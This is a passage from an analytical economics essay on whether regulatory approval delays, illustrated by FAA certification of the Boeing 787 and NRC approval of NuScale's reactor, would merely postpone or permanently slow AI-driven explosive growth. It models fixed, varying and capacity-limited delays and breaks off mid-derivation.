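# Approval Delays and Approval Capacity: When Regulation Postpones Fast Growth and When It Limits the Rate

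## What product approval involves and where the time goes

New aircraft, reactors, medicines and many other products need a regulator's approval before anyone may sell or use them. If the rate of invention began to grow exponentially, would a five-year approval process delay fast growth by five years, or would it slow growth permanently?

Approval here means any decision by a regulator to allow the sale or use of a product or design. Aviation regulators call it certification, and nuclear regulators use both "certification" and "licensing". Its effect on growth has drawn attention because some economists and AI researchers think AI could take over much of the work of invention and bring explosive growth, meaning that world output would grow more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. How much approval would slow that growth depends on what takes up the years between an application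 and a decision, because some of that time stays the same however many companies apply, while some increases with the number of applications.

### From application to decision

The Boeing 787 airliner and a small reactor from the Oregon company NuScale Power are two completed cases with good public records. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the airliner and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the reactor. Both went through roughly the same steps: application, agreement on the rules that apply, the applicant's tests, the regulator's review and the decision. (The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) lists seven phases, two of which concern the factory.)

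Boeing applied on 28 March 2003, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Production of Boeing 787 Dreamliner* (2011). At this stage the FAA assigns a project manager and works out how many staff the project will need. NuScale applied on 31 December 2016, and the NRC accepted the design for review in March 2017 (NRC, 2020). The application was 12,000 pages long, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* (2020). In July 2012, more than four years before it applied, NuScale sent the NRC an analysis of where its design departed from the traditional ways of meeting the rules. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022) lists this step among the good practices of the case.

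Next the two sides settle which rules the design must meet. Most of the rules for an aircraft already exist, but a new design can break an assumption behind them. The 787 is about half composite material by weight, and the FAA had assumed an aluminium skin in its fire rule for fuselages. In such cases the FAA writes special conditions, extra requirements for one design. It wrote 15 for the 787, and GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2011), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, examined the five that dealt with the composite fuselage and wings. One required Boeing to show that the wings and fuel tanks could withstand a pool of burning fuel for at least five minutes. The steps overlap a good deal in practice. The five conditions took effect between September 2007 and December 2010, so the FAA was still settling rules more than seven years after the application and eight months before the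 decision.

The company and the regulator also agree on a means of compliance, the methods the company will use to prove that it meets each rule. Archer Aviation, an electric air taxi maker founded in 2018, reached this agreement in January 2026, according to Gulf News' *Joby, Archer ramp up air taxi certification, production drive* (2026). Once the FAA accepts these methods, the company can run its tests knowing that the FAA will count the results.

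The 787 first flew on 15 December 2009. Before FAA pilots evaluate a new aircraft in flight, the agency must issue a type inspection authorization. It gave the 787 a full authorization within five months of the first flight, while the 737-8 needed only six weeks, according to Informa Markets (2021). Six test aircraft then flew more than 4,645 hours, about a quarter of them with FAA crews. NuScale's testing went less smoothly. When the company applied, it had not finished the tests and engineering evaluations for a new valve system in the reactor's emergency cooling. It ran them while the NRC was reviewing the design, and the results forced changes that both NuScale and the NRC then had to analyse again.

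During a review, the regulator reads, questions and checks what the applicant submits. For the structure of the 787 alone, GAO counted 904 items that Boeing had to deliver for FAA approval, and FAA specialists logged more than 200,000 hours on the whole aircraft. The NRC split its work on NuScale into six phases, and its *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design* lists when each ended. Staff finished a preliminary evaluation and a first round of questions in April 2018, a fuller evaluation with some open issues in July 2019, and a version with no open issues in December 2019. An independent advisory committee completed its review in July 2020. The NRC issued the final safety report on 28 August 2020, within its planned 42 months.

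The FAA presented Boeing with its certificates on 26 August 2011, eight years and five months after the application. NuScale received a first form of approval on 11 September 2020, according to the NRC's *Application Documents for the NuScale US600 Design*, and later applications for a plant could already cite it. Full certification required a change to federal regulations, which the commissioners voted for in July 2022, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Final rule certifying NuScale SMR design published*. The rule took effect on 21 February 2023 (NRC, 2023), a little over six years after NuScale applied. Almost thirty months of that time came after the safety review had ended.

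Joby Aviation's S4, an electric air taxi that takes off vertically and carries a pilot and four passengers, is still going through FAA approval. Joby divides the process into five stages. By 30 October 2026 it had finished three, and it reported that its own share of the stage four work was 83% complete and the FAA's 78%, according to Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat* (2026). The company expects to train FAA pilots and continue its own test flights in the first half of 2027, and the FAA's evaluation flights will start only after that. As of 12 November 2026 Joby had announced no date for its certificate, according to Ryan (2026), in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*.

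### Designs, units and sites

Joby wants a type certificate, which approves a design and allows a manufacturer to build any number of aircraft that conform to it. Two other approvals depend on it: a production certificate, which covers the factory, its tooling and its quality controls, and an airworthiness certificate, which covers a single aircraft. According to GAO, if the factory has a production certificate, the FAA typically issues each aircraft's airworthiness certificate as a matter of routine. Otherwise, the FAA inspects every aircraft against the design.

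One decision on a design can therefore hold up or release a very large number of products. When the FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, customers had 1,555 of them on order, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). A manufacturer can build more copies of an approved design without a new type certificate, but a changed design needs at least an amended one, and amendments can be slow. The FAA (2026) described its work on the smaller 737 MAX 7, a variant of an aircraft already in service, as "almost a decade of extensive review".

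A utility that picks a certified reactor design must still obtain a licence to build and operate a plant at a particular site. Opponents cannot challenge the design in court again during that licensing, an NRC spokesman told Fortune (2023). Between the mid-1990s and March 2022, the NRC certified seven designs and completed its review of eight licence applications, which covered 14 reactors. Building more copies of a certified reactor therefore still requires some new review for each site, though much less than a new design would.

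### Three parts of the elapsed time

People usually quote the elapsed time from application to decision, but this figure combines parts that would respond very differently to a surge of applications.

Some of the approval time goes on tests of a set length. Rolls-Royce (2007) had to put its engine for the 787 through a 150-hour type test and a separate test of 1,000 cycles. Running an engine for 150 hours takes more than six days, however many companies are applying. Applicants with their own equipment can run their tests at the same time, so this part behaves as a fixed delay, a lag that does not change with the number of applications. But the fixed part may be much shorter than the whole test programme. GE Aerospace spent two years on ground and flight tests of its own 787 engine, running nine engines for a total of more than 3,600 hours, which averages about 17 days of continuous running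 per engine. A company in more of a hurry might shorten some of the remaining time with more engines or faster analysis. This leaves aside whether calculation can replace some of the physical tests.

Review work, by contrast, uses the regulator's staff time. The FAA's 200,000 hours on the 787 equal about 110 years of full-time work for one person, at 1,800 hours a year. Ten such aircraft would need two million hours, and the FAA could keep to the same timetable only with roughly ten times the staff or much less work per aircraft. The hours needed also depend on the application. NRC staff tracked 29 especially difficult issues in the NuScale review and attributed a significant number of additional hours to design changes and late test data. A more finished application would have taken them fewer hours. The NRC approved NuScale's successor design in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule.

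The remaining part is the time a finished application waits because the people who could examine it are busy with others. This wait is close to zero when the regulator has spare staff. When applications arrive faster than the regulator can decide them, the wait grows with the queue and can exceed the other two parts combined. Published milestones rarely show it separately. The five-point gap between Joby's progress and the FAA's is a rough proxy at best, because it includes documents under review as well as those nobody has opened. In NuScale's case, some of the recorded waiting was the NRC waiting for the company. The NRC proposed that NuScale answer staff questions within 30 days, NuScale asked for 60, and it met the 60-day limit about 70% of the time in the main design review.

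Much of the elapsed time falls outside these parts. The 787 took six years and eight months to go from application to first flight, and Boeing asked the FAA to extend the application four times because of trouble in its own development and production. The certificate came only twenty months after the first flight. The NTSB's *Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* reports that an earlier Boeing airliner, the 777, completed its whole certification in four years with more than 7,000 flight hours. The 787's extra years therefore do not reflect a heavier programme of test flights. Boeing's 777X, still awaiting approval in late 2026, is seven years late. Bloomberg's *Boeing Shares Fall as Company Sees 777X Tests Spilling Into 2027* (2026) reports that the company said in September that some tests might slip into 2027 and blamed a seal in the engine that itself still needed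 certification.

Approval alone therefore delayed the 787 by less than eight years and five months. Nobody can subtract the company's share exactly, because regulators' demands also create engineering work. Before approving the MAX 7, for example, the FAA required a redesigned engine anti-ice system and changes to the crew's warnings. NuScale's last thirty months were spent turning a finished safety review into a regulation, with public comment and a vote. That time is also hard to divide, because the published dates do not separate the staff's work from idle time.

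### Growth rates, levels and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at N₀ and grows at a continuous yearly rate g, its size after t years is N₀ × e^(gt), where e is about 2.718. It doubles every 0.693/g years, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693. Something that doubles every year therefore has g = 0.693, even though it increases by 100% over the year. World output would double in about 23 years at 3% growth a year, and in about 2.6 years at 30%.

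Suppose 100 new products reach the market in year 0 and the number doubles every year. Regulation could reduce this number in two ways. A level effect lowers it by a constant proportion, here one half. A rate effect slows its growth, here to doubling every two years (g = 0.347).

| Year | No regulation | Level effect | Rate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
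| 4 | 1,600 | 800 | 400 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 51,200 | 3,200 |

The level effect looks worse at first, but the two are equal by year 2. Under the rate effect, the market in year 10 has one thirty-second of the products it would otherwise have had, compared with one half under the level effect. Under the level effect, the market is always exactly one year behind where it would have been, while under the rate effect the lag grows from one year in year 2 to five years in year 10 and ten years in year 20.

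## When a fixed delay only moves growth later

A fixed delay produces a level effect. Suppose the total number of inventions at time t is I₀ × e^(gt), and each one reaches the market T years after its invention. The products in use at time t are then the inventions that already existed at time t − T:

Inventions in use = I₀ × e^(g(t − T)) = e^(−gT) × I₀ × e^(gt)

The factor e^(−gT) is constant over time, so inventions in use grow at the same rate, g, as inventions themselves, but their number is always lower by the same proportion. That proportion depends on both the growth rate and the delay. For a delay of five years, it is as follows.

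| Growth of inventions | In use, as a share of the no-delay level | Shortfall | Gain if the delay were four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 86% | 14% | 3% |
| 30% a year | 27% | 73% | 30% |
| Doubling every year | 3% (1/32) | 97% | 100% |

(The growth figures are for a full year, so 30% corresponds to a continuous rate of g = 0.262.)

The wait is five years in every row. At 3% growth, the inventions of the last five years are a small part of all inventions, so doing without them makes little difference. When inventions double every year, 31 out of every 32 are less than five years old and still waiting. Output need not fall in proportion to the number of inventions waiting, because some inventions matter far more than others.

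Economists have used the same model for other kinds of delay. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966), Nelson and Phelps studied the lag between a technique's creation and its adoption, which they expected to be shorter where managers were better educated. They too found that a constant lag lowers the level of technology in use without changing its growth rate. They also showed that shortening the lag is worth more when technology advances faster. As the last column of the table shows, approving products one year sooner adds 3% to the products in use at the slowest growth rate and doubles them at the fastest.

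Now suppose inventions grow at 3% a year until year 0, when there are 100 of them, and at 30% a year after that. For the next five years the regulator is still approving products from before the change, so the number in use keeps growing at 3%, from 86 to 100, while inventions reach 371. From year 5 the number in use also grows at 30%, and it reaches 371 in year 10, when there are 1,379 inventions. Approval has postponed fast growth by five years without slowing it. Between year 0 and year 5, though, someone who looked only at the products on sale could not tell whether approval was postponing fast growth or preventing it.

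### Delays that vary

Real approval times differ from product to product, as they did for the Boeing 787 and 777. Nelson and Phelps made a related objection to their own first model, which they thought unreasonable because it assumed the same lag for a very profitable technique as for a marginal one. In their second model, the technology in use closes a fixed fraction of its distance to the best available technology each year. For approvals, this is as if every waiting product had the same chance of a decision at any moment, however long it had already waited.

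In the long run the technology in use still grows at g, but the loss is smaller than when every product waits equally long. If the average wait is T, the share in use is 1/(1 + gT). With an average wait of five years, that is 43% when inventions grow at 30% a year, compared with 27% when every product waits exactly five years. When inventions double every year, it is 22%, compared with 3%. The loss is smaller because the products approved early come from a more recent and much larger set of inventions. A calculation from the average approval time alone will therefore overstate the loss, and could do so badly in a fast-growing world.

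The growth rate does change if the delay itself gets longer or shorter over time. Write T(t) for the delay of the products that reach the market at time t. The logarithm of the number in use is then a constant plus g × (t − T(t)), and its rate of change is the growth rate:

Growth of inventions in use = g × (1 − dT/dt)

Here dT/dt is the number of years by which the delay lengthens each year. If the delay goes from five years to five and a half over a year, the market receives only six months' worth of new inventions that year. At that rate, inventions that double every year would double in use only every two years. This is the rate effect from the earlier table. A delay that lengthened by a full year every year would stop growth in use.

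A shrinking delay speeds up growth, but only for a time. Suppose inventions grow at 30% a year and the regulator cuts the delay from five years to three over a period of four years. The number in use grows at about 48% a year during the cut, then goes back to growing at 30%. Over those four years, it rises from 27% to 46% of what it would be with no delay. A regulator can add only a limited amount of growth this way, because a delay cannot fall below zero. But a delay can keep lengthening indefinitely, and can hold growth down for as long as it does.

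Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated how long 25 major technologies of the last two centuries took to arrive in 139 countries. The average lag, from all causes, was 42 years. Over time, lags fell more in the countries that were slow to adopt than in the quick ones. By the formula, this alone should have helped the slow countries catch up, but their incomes fell further behind. Comin and Mestieri attribute the twentieth-century part of this divergence to a widening gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they used a technology once they had it. Approval likewise only lets a product onto the market, and faster approval does not shorten the time the product then takes to spread.

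### Conditions for a pure shift

Approval postpones growth without slowing it if two conditions hold. The delay must not depend on how many applications arrive, and later inventions must not need earlier ones to be in use.

Tests of a set length take the same time however many applications there are, but review times hold steady only if the regulator's staff grows with the number of applications. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 drug applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 1977 to 2000. Review times were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff. The delay for a new drug therefore depended partly on the agency's budget, and it would probably have lengthened if applications had multiplied without an increase in staff.

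A fixed approval delay only moves growth later if developers can design the next invention before the last one is approved. A chemist who needs only laboratory data can design the next drug while the regulator reviews the last one. But an aircraft maker that needs some years of airline service from one model before it can design the next has to wait for approval again in every generation.

### Whether delay discourages invention

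The derivation also depends on the delay not changing the number of inventions. But a company that expects to wait years for approval may decide that a product isn't worth developing, in which case it never reaches the market.

Patents make this more likely. Drug companies almost always hold the main patents on a drug before clinical trials begin, and a US patent lasts 20 years from filing, so each further year before approval costs them a year of protected sales. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, set out the effect in a simple model. Take a firm that values each year's income 10% less than the previous year's and loses all its profit to imitators when the patent expires. With no delay, its 20 protected years are worth as much as 8.8 years of income today. With a delay of five years, the remaining 15 are worth 4.7, which is 47% less. Society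 also loses by waiting, but at the same discount rate the value of a product that stays useful indefinitely falls by only 41%. Firms therefore have a stronger reason than society does to avoid slow projects. (A US law of 1984 gives back part of the loss, with half a year of extra patent life for each year in trials, up to five years.)

Products that nobody developed leave no record, which makes the effect hard to measure. Budish and colleagues got around this by studying cancer. A company usually has to show that a new cancer drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longer when patients would survive longer anyway. Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 illustrate the difference. A private company paid for a three-year trial on patients whose cancer had spread. The government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial on patients with an early form of the disease.

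One study divided cancers by organ and stage into 201 groups and counted the trials open to each between 1973 and 2011. It used the five-year survival rate as a proxy for trial length. Groups with a survival rate ten percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials. The pattern held after adjusting for the number of patients in each group.

This could mean that early-stage cancers are harder to study or that demand for treatments is weaker. Leukaemias and lymphomas provide a test, because the FDA has long accepted blood counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug for them works. These surrogate endpoints stand in for survival and give a result much sooner. Among these blood cancers, patient groups with longer survival did not have fewer trials. Where patients die quickly and a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. If blood cancers were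 easier to treat for some other reason, they should have attracted more trials there too. This is fairly good evidence that the length of the trials itself discouraged companies.

Public funders also avoided slow projects, though less strongly than private ones. Each ten-point increase in survival was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and 13% fewer privately funded ones. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a recorded sponsor, essentially all were public.

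Budish and colleagues used the comparison with blood cancers to estimate that one more year of delay changes research investment by 7% to 23%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure and knew of no other estimate to compare it with. It is also an imperfect guide to the effect of regulation in general, because the delay in their data is mostly the time it takes to see whether patients live longer, and doctors might ask for much of that evidence even if no regulator did. A company that avoids a slow cancer project can also move its money to a quicker one, so some of the research missing from early-stage cancers may have gone into late-stage ones. If every product had to wait longer, companies would have no quicker project to move to, and total research might fall by less than the estimate implies.

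*An exploratory study of FDA new drug review times* (Vernon, Golec and colleagues, 2009) provides some more direct evidence on the regulator's own share of the delay. It used research spending at seven large US drug companies from 1990 to 1999, when FDA approval times fell significantly. The working-paper version, *FDA New Drug Approval Times, Prescription Drug User Fees*, estimated that a 10% cut in approval times raised research spending by 1.7%, after allowing for profitability and cash flow. If a review takes two years, a 10% cut is about ten weeks, so the effect works out at 8% or 9% for a full year, close to the bottom of the range from the cancer trials. But seven companies in one decade are a small sample, and drug companies depend on patents more than most companies do.

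Taken at face value, a 7% to 23% loss of research for each year of delay would compound to roughly 30% to 70% over five years. If inventions fell in proportion to research, a five-year delay at 30% growth would leave the market with between 8% and 19% of the products it would otherwise have, compared with 27% if the delay only moved growth later. This additional loss is large, but the estimates behind it come from periods of much slower growth. It is still a level effect, because a constant delay that removes a constant share of inventions leaves the rest growing at g.

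The share may change while growth is speeding up. Budish and colleagues assumed a fixed yearly chance that something better replaces a product. That chance would presumably rise if inventions arrived faster. At 5% a year, a new product has a 77% chance of still being useful after a five-year wait, but at 30% a year the chance is only 17%. Companies would drop more projects as the odds worsened, so the number of inventions would grow more slowly than it otherwise would until the odds stopped changing. Growth would then return to g unless the lost research also slowed later invention, for example because companies fund new projects from the sales of earlier ones.

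## When each generation must wait for approval

If each new factory has to wait before it can open, an economy that uses the output of its factories to build more factories is in the same position as an aircraft maker that waits for approval in every generation. This recurring delay lowers the growth rate itself.

### A lag inside the loop

Let K be the productive capital in use, meaning factories, machines and power plants. Each unit of it makes *a* units of new capital a year, and all of that goes back into production. With no delay, K would grow at the rate *a*. If new capital has to wait T years before it can operate, the capital that enters use today is whatever the economy made T years ago, when it had less to make it with:

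dK/dt = a × K(t − T)

In steady growth K is K₀ × e^(gt). The left side then equals g × K(t), and K(t − T) equals e^(−gT) × K(t), which leaves

g = a × e^(−gT), or g × e^(gT) = a

When the delay lay outside the loop, the factor e^(−gT) reduced the number of inventions in use. Inside the loop it reduces the growth rate. The table solves the equation for an economy that could grow at 0.8 a year without a lag and for one that could grow at 0.03. (The figures are arithmetic from the equation, not estimates for any real economy.)

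| Lag | Growth rate if a = 0.8 | Growth over a full year | Doubling time | Growth rate if a = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 123% | 0.9 years | 0.030 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 63% | 1.4 years | 0.029 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 46% | 1.8 years | 0.028 |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 27% | 2.9 years | 0.026 |
| 10 years | 0.16 | 17% | 4.3 years | 0.024 |

A five-year lag cuts the fast economy's growth rate by 70% and the slow one's by about an eighth, so experience from slow economies is a poor guide to what the same approval process would do in a fast one. The gap in output also keeps widening when the lag is inside the loop. The fast economy with the lag would have about 1/270 as much capital as the one without it after ten years, and less than 1/70,000 as much after twenty. A five-year delay outside the loop, at a growth rate of 0.8, would instead keep the share of products in use constant at 1/55.

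An approval lag in each generation reduces the benefit of better technology. If each factory produced twice as much, so that *a* rose from 0.8 to 1.6, growth without a lag would double, but with a five-year lag it would rise only from 0.24 to 0.32. Halving the lag instead would raise growth slightly more, to 0.34. That increase would be permanent, whereas shortening a delay outside the loop speeds up growth only while the delay is getting shorter.

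Economists have studied the same equation under the name "time to build". Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, proved that an economy of this kind has a single steady growth rate but reaches it through oscillations. A burst of investment leads to a burst of output only after the lag has passed. For some years after a regulator introduces a new waiting period, the growth rate might therefore be a poor guide to its long-run level.

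### Construction lags in a detailed model

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, included lags in a much more detailed model of US industry in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used government tables of what 398 industries buy from one another, and figures on each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. He assumed that AI and robots do all the work, that production methods stay the same and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Growth then depends on how quickly machines and buildings can produce more of themselves.

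Binder looked for the mix of industries that can grow fastest while supplying each other. In that mix, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. If plants run around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, and a robot body costs $30,000, output grows at 0.79 a year and doubles in about ten and a half months.

To include a lag, he multiplied the capital that each industry needs by e^(gL), where L is the time between making a good and putting it to use. The faster the economy grows, the more it loses when goods sit idle. But the growth rate also depends on how much capital each industry needs, so he guessed a rate, solved the model, and repeated this until the rate stopped changing. With a single industry, the calculation reduces to the equation above. His results include these yearly growth rates.

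| Lag for equipment | No lag for structures | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Where both lags are six months, the single-industry equation gives 0.59, very close to Binder's 0.58.

None of these construction lags includes time for approval. Binder also counts only about half of a building's construction time as lag, because a builder pays for the last materials just before the building opens. Most factories take one to two years to build, so their lag is six months to a year. Fernández and Ruiz, in *Time-to build, growth and welfare*, likewise found that growth depends on how a project's spending is spread over time.

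The timing of approval matters for the same reason. If a regulator inspects a finished factory before letting it open, all the capital in it sits idle during the wait. A factory that takes two years to build has a one-year lag. If every such factory had to wait another year for permission to operate, the lag would become two years, and growth in Binder's model would fall from 0.60 to 0.49. Waiting for approval before construction ties up much less capital, because the company has spent little by then. The company can also apply for sites years ahead if it can predict how many it will need.

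Binder's lags for structures stop at two years, but a rough extension is possible. Suppose a share *s* of capital waits T years, the rest enters use at once, and production needs both. Growth then solves

g × (1 − s + s × e^(gT)) = a

With *a* at 0.79 and *s* at 40%, a share chosen to fit his table, this gives 0.60 for a one-year lag and 0.48 for two years, almost the same as his model. For five years it gives 0.31. So a five-year lag would remove about 60% of the growth rate if only structures had to wait, compared with 70% if everything did. Exempting more than half of all capital would help little, because the exempt machines would still need buildings.

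### When some products arrive early

When approval times vary, the quick decisions matter most in a loop. If every waiting product has the same chance of approval at any moment, the factor e^(−gT) again becomes 1/(1 + gT), where T is the average wait, and growth solves

g × (1 + gT) = a

With *a* at 0.8 and waits that vary around an average of five years, growth is 0.31 a year, compared with 0.24 when every product waits exactly five years. A third of the products are approved within two years and account for almost two-thirds of the growth, because they start producing further capital while the others are still waiting. The 14% that wait more than ten years contribute less than 1%.

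Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, used a version of this equation to test whether delays in investment would prevent explosive growth. They assumed that the investment taking effect today is a weighted average of past spending, with less weight on spending from longer ago. Their growth rate is the positive solution of

g² + ηg − Asη = 0

Here A is yearly output per unit of capital and *s* is the share of output that people save, so the product A*s* corresponds to *a*. The speed at which investment responds is η, and the average delay is 1/η. Dividing by η gives the equation for a varying wait.

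They expected the average delay, 1/η, to be a few years. When it equals 1/(As), the growth rate falls to 61.8% of what it would be without delay. They concluded that they could safely ignore an effect of this size because they were much less certain about A and *s*. That seems reasonable for short delays. But if As is 0.8, an average delay of only fifteen months reduces the growth rate to 61.8%, and an average delay of five years would reduce it to 39%.

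Even a short delay matters if growth barely reaches the threshold for explosive growth, which the paper sets at a rate of 0.3. In its main calculation, an economy that saves about 20% of its output reaches that rate. Under the paper's delay formula, an average delay of three years would cut the rate to 0.19, and the economy would have to save about 38% of its output to get back to 0.3.

The distribution of waits can matter as much as their average. With *a* at 0.8 and an average wait of five years, output grows 37% a year if waits vary as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, and 27% if they are all the same. Only the first rate is above the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth.

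But variation helps only if the products that arrive early are useful without the late ones. Suppose half of all new capital enters use at once and the other half waits ten years. If any piece of capital can work alone, growth is 0.41 a year. If every factory needs one part of each kind, growth is 0.20 a year, lower than if all parts waited five years. A regulator that approves most products quickly could still hold growth down if the few it approves slowly are parts that everything else needs.

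### Whether the lag limits the doubling time

An economy can double in less time than its lag. In the table for *a* = 0.8, capital doubles every 2.9 years with a five-year lag.

The reason is that capacity can more than double in one generation. If each generation takes T years and multiplies capacity by R, then

Doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln R

| Capacity after one generation (R) | Doubling time | With a five-year lag |
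|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 3.8 × T | 19 years |
| 1.5 times | 1.7 × T | 8.5 years |
| 2 times | T | 5 years |
| 4 times | T/2 | 2.5 years |
| 10 times | 0.3 × T | 1.5 years |

The lag is a floor on the doubling time only if R is 2 or less. In the delay equation, R rises with the lag because existing factories have more time to build. When *a* is 0.8, capacity grows by a factor of 1.6 during a one-year lag and 3.3 during a five-year lag. Capacity more than doubles during a lag whenever *a* × T is above about 1.39. In Binder's model, a two-year lag that applies only to structures gives a doubling time of 1.4 years.

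Shorter doubling times still become harder and harder to reach. Doubling every two and a half years instead of every five takes a fourfold increase per generation, and halving the time again takes a sixteenfold increase per generation.

The doubling time under an approval delay depends heavily on what R measures. If a generation means more copies of an approved machine, a factory might build many of them in five years, and R could be large. If it means a new design, R measures how much better that design is than the last. A 20% improvement would be respectable in a mature industry, but with a five-year lag per generation, doubling would take nineteen years.

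### Copies and new designs

Growth can come from making more copies of approved designs (a replication loop) or from designing better products, each of which needs a new approval (an improvement loop).

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* draws much the same line for AI chips. One loop runs through better chip technology and another through more chip factories, and each has its own time lag. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.)

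The replication loop can run for a long time without new design approvals, just as manufacturers can keep building aircraft under an existing type certificate. If a new kind of machine needed five years for its first approval, it would start to multiply five years later, but its numbers would then grow as fast as they would have without the wait.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) bases his calculation entirely on replication, stressing that an economy able to build its own workers can grow by building more of them, without any new ideas. He also argues that slow adoption of AI would at worst postpone this growth. The same is true of an approval needed only once, before the copying starts, but not of one that every factory or power plant has to wait for. Forethought, introducing an interview with him in *how fast is post agi growth*, says the yearly doubling holds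 even under "heavy regulation", but Binder's table of lags does not test that claim.

Power plants could be an important exception to free copying. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. If the economy also stopped burning coal and gas, it would need to electrify. In his model, growth is 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, before any lags. If the separate licence for each reactor site held up capital, nuclear power's small advantage could easily disappear.

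The improvement loop has a much larger effect on growth if nothing delays it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, considers robots that build robots. With constant technology, their number grows at a constant rate. If a better design makes them twice as easy to build, the growth rate doubles. To estimate how often that might happen, Forethought collected data on how costs fell as production grew. Costs halved after production doubled 1 to 2.5 times for hardware, 2 to 10 times for energy and about 3 times for the economy as a whole. For robots, Forethought expects this to take between one and five doublings.

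Waiting for approval would hold back this acceleration even if copying continued freely. Suppose robots multiply at a rate of 0.8 a year, and three doublings provide enough experience to develop a design that doubles the growth rate. With no approval requirement, the better design arrives after 2.6 years, the next one 1.3 years later, and the one after that in less than eight months. Because each interval is half the previous one, growth would mathematically become infinite after 5.2 years, though physical limits would stop it first.

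Suppose each design needs five years for approval, and the next one needs experience with the approved version. The growth rate doubles after 7.6 years, again after about 14, and a third time after nearly 20. Growth still accelerates, but it cannot become infinite on any date, because everything that enters use during a five-year wait already existed in some form, and in a finite amount, when the wait began. Subwiki's *Long-run economic growth model*, an article on a small economics wiki, makes the same point about models of accelerating growth in general.

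By the time the first better robot design was approved, robots of the old design would have multiplied more than 400-fold, if materials and energy allowed. Requiring approval for new designs would therefore not by itself prevent explosive growth in an economy that had already automated production. It could matter more in an economy that had not, because the first gains there would have to come from new products.

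### Overlapping generations

The calculation for robots assumed that designers wait for each approval before starting the next design, but they can often start earlier. The growth rate depends on the interval between the start of one design and the start of the next, so approval time affects the rate only if it falls within that interval.

Take products that need two years of design and five years for approval, with each generation 50% better than the last. The table shows how the doubling time depends on when the next design can begin. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

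| Next design can begin | Interval | Doubling time | Doubling time if approval took four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the last design is finished | 2 years | 3.4 years | 3.4 years |
| After two years of tests during approval | 4 years | 6.8 years | 6.8 years |
| At approval | 7 years | 12.0 years | 10.3 years |
| After three years in service | 10 years | 17.1 years | 15.4 years |

If the next design needs only the finished plans of the last one, up to three designs from one company can be going through approval at once. Every product still reaches the market five years after its design is finished, but the growth rate is the same as with no approval. Faster approval would bring every product to market a year earlier without changing the growth rate. It raises the growth rate only in the last two rows.

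The approval process produces some of the information designers need. For example, engineers could learn from the Boeing 787's test flights long before any airline carried passengers in it. A company can also plan a later design around several possible test results, though it may have to discard some of the work.

Other information comes only from products in use. A fault that occurs once in a million flight hours would have had less than a 1% chance of appearing in the 787's roughly 4,600 hours of test flights. If the next design depends on finding and fixing such faults, it has to wait until the current one is approved and a fleet is in service.

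Replication shortens part of that wait. A fleet of 500 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would log 1.5 million hours in its first year and probably encounter the fault at least once. A fleet ten times as large would log the same hours in little more than a month. An economy that could copy approved products very quickly would find rare faults sooner. Damage from slow processes such as corrosion would still take years to appear, because ten thousand one-year-old aircraft do not show what happens to an aircraft at twenty. Where designers need that kind of evidence, the interval stays long whatever the size of the fleet, unless they can predict ageing another way.

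A company also cannot get around the wait by running two programmes half a cycle apart. It would launch products twice as often, but each would build on service experience with a model from a full cycle earlier. If each model is 50% better than the one it builds on, the best product on the market still improves by only 50% per cycle.

Overlap also means more work for the regulator. A company that waits for each approval has at most one design under review, while one that finishes a design every two years has two or three. The regulator therefore needs more staff to keep the delay at five years.

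## When review capacity limits the rate

If a regulator's staff grows more slowly than the number of applications it receives, the delay will lengthen beyond five years. The two growth rates determine how fast the delay grows.

### How fast the wait lengthens

Suppose a regulator receives 100 applications a year, can decide 100 a year and has no backlog. From year 0, applications grow at a continuous rate g and capacity at a slower rate h. The regulator takes applications in the order they arrive and approves them all. (Rejecting a constant share would not change the growth rates. Tests of a set length would add the same number of years throughout.)

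Approvals then grow at h, because the regulator always has more work than it can do. To find the wait, take an application that arrives at time s and gets its decision at time t. By time t the regulator has decided everything that arrived up to s and nothing that arrived later, so total decisions up to t equal total applications up to s:

(e^(gs) − 1)/g = (e^(ht) − 1)/h

After enough years the exponentials dwarf the 1s. The two sides can stay equal only if gs and ht rise by the same amount, so s advances by h/g years for every year that t does. The wait is t − s, which gives

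Yearly lengthening of the wait = 1 − h/g

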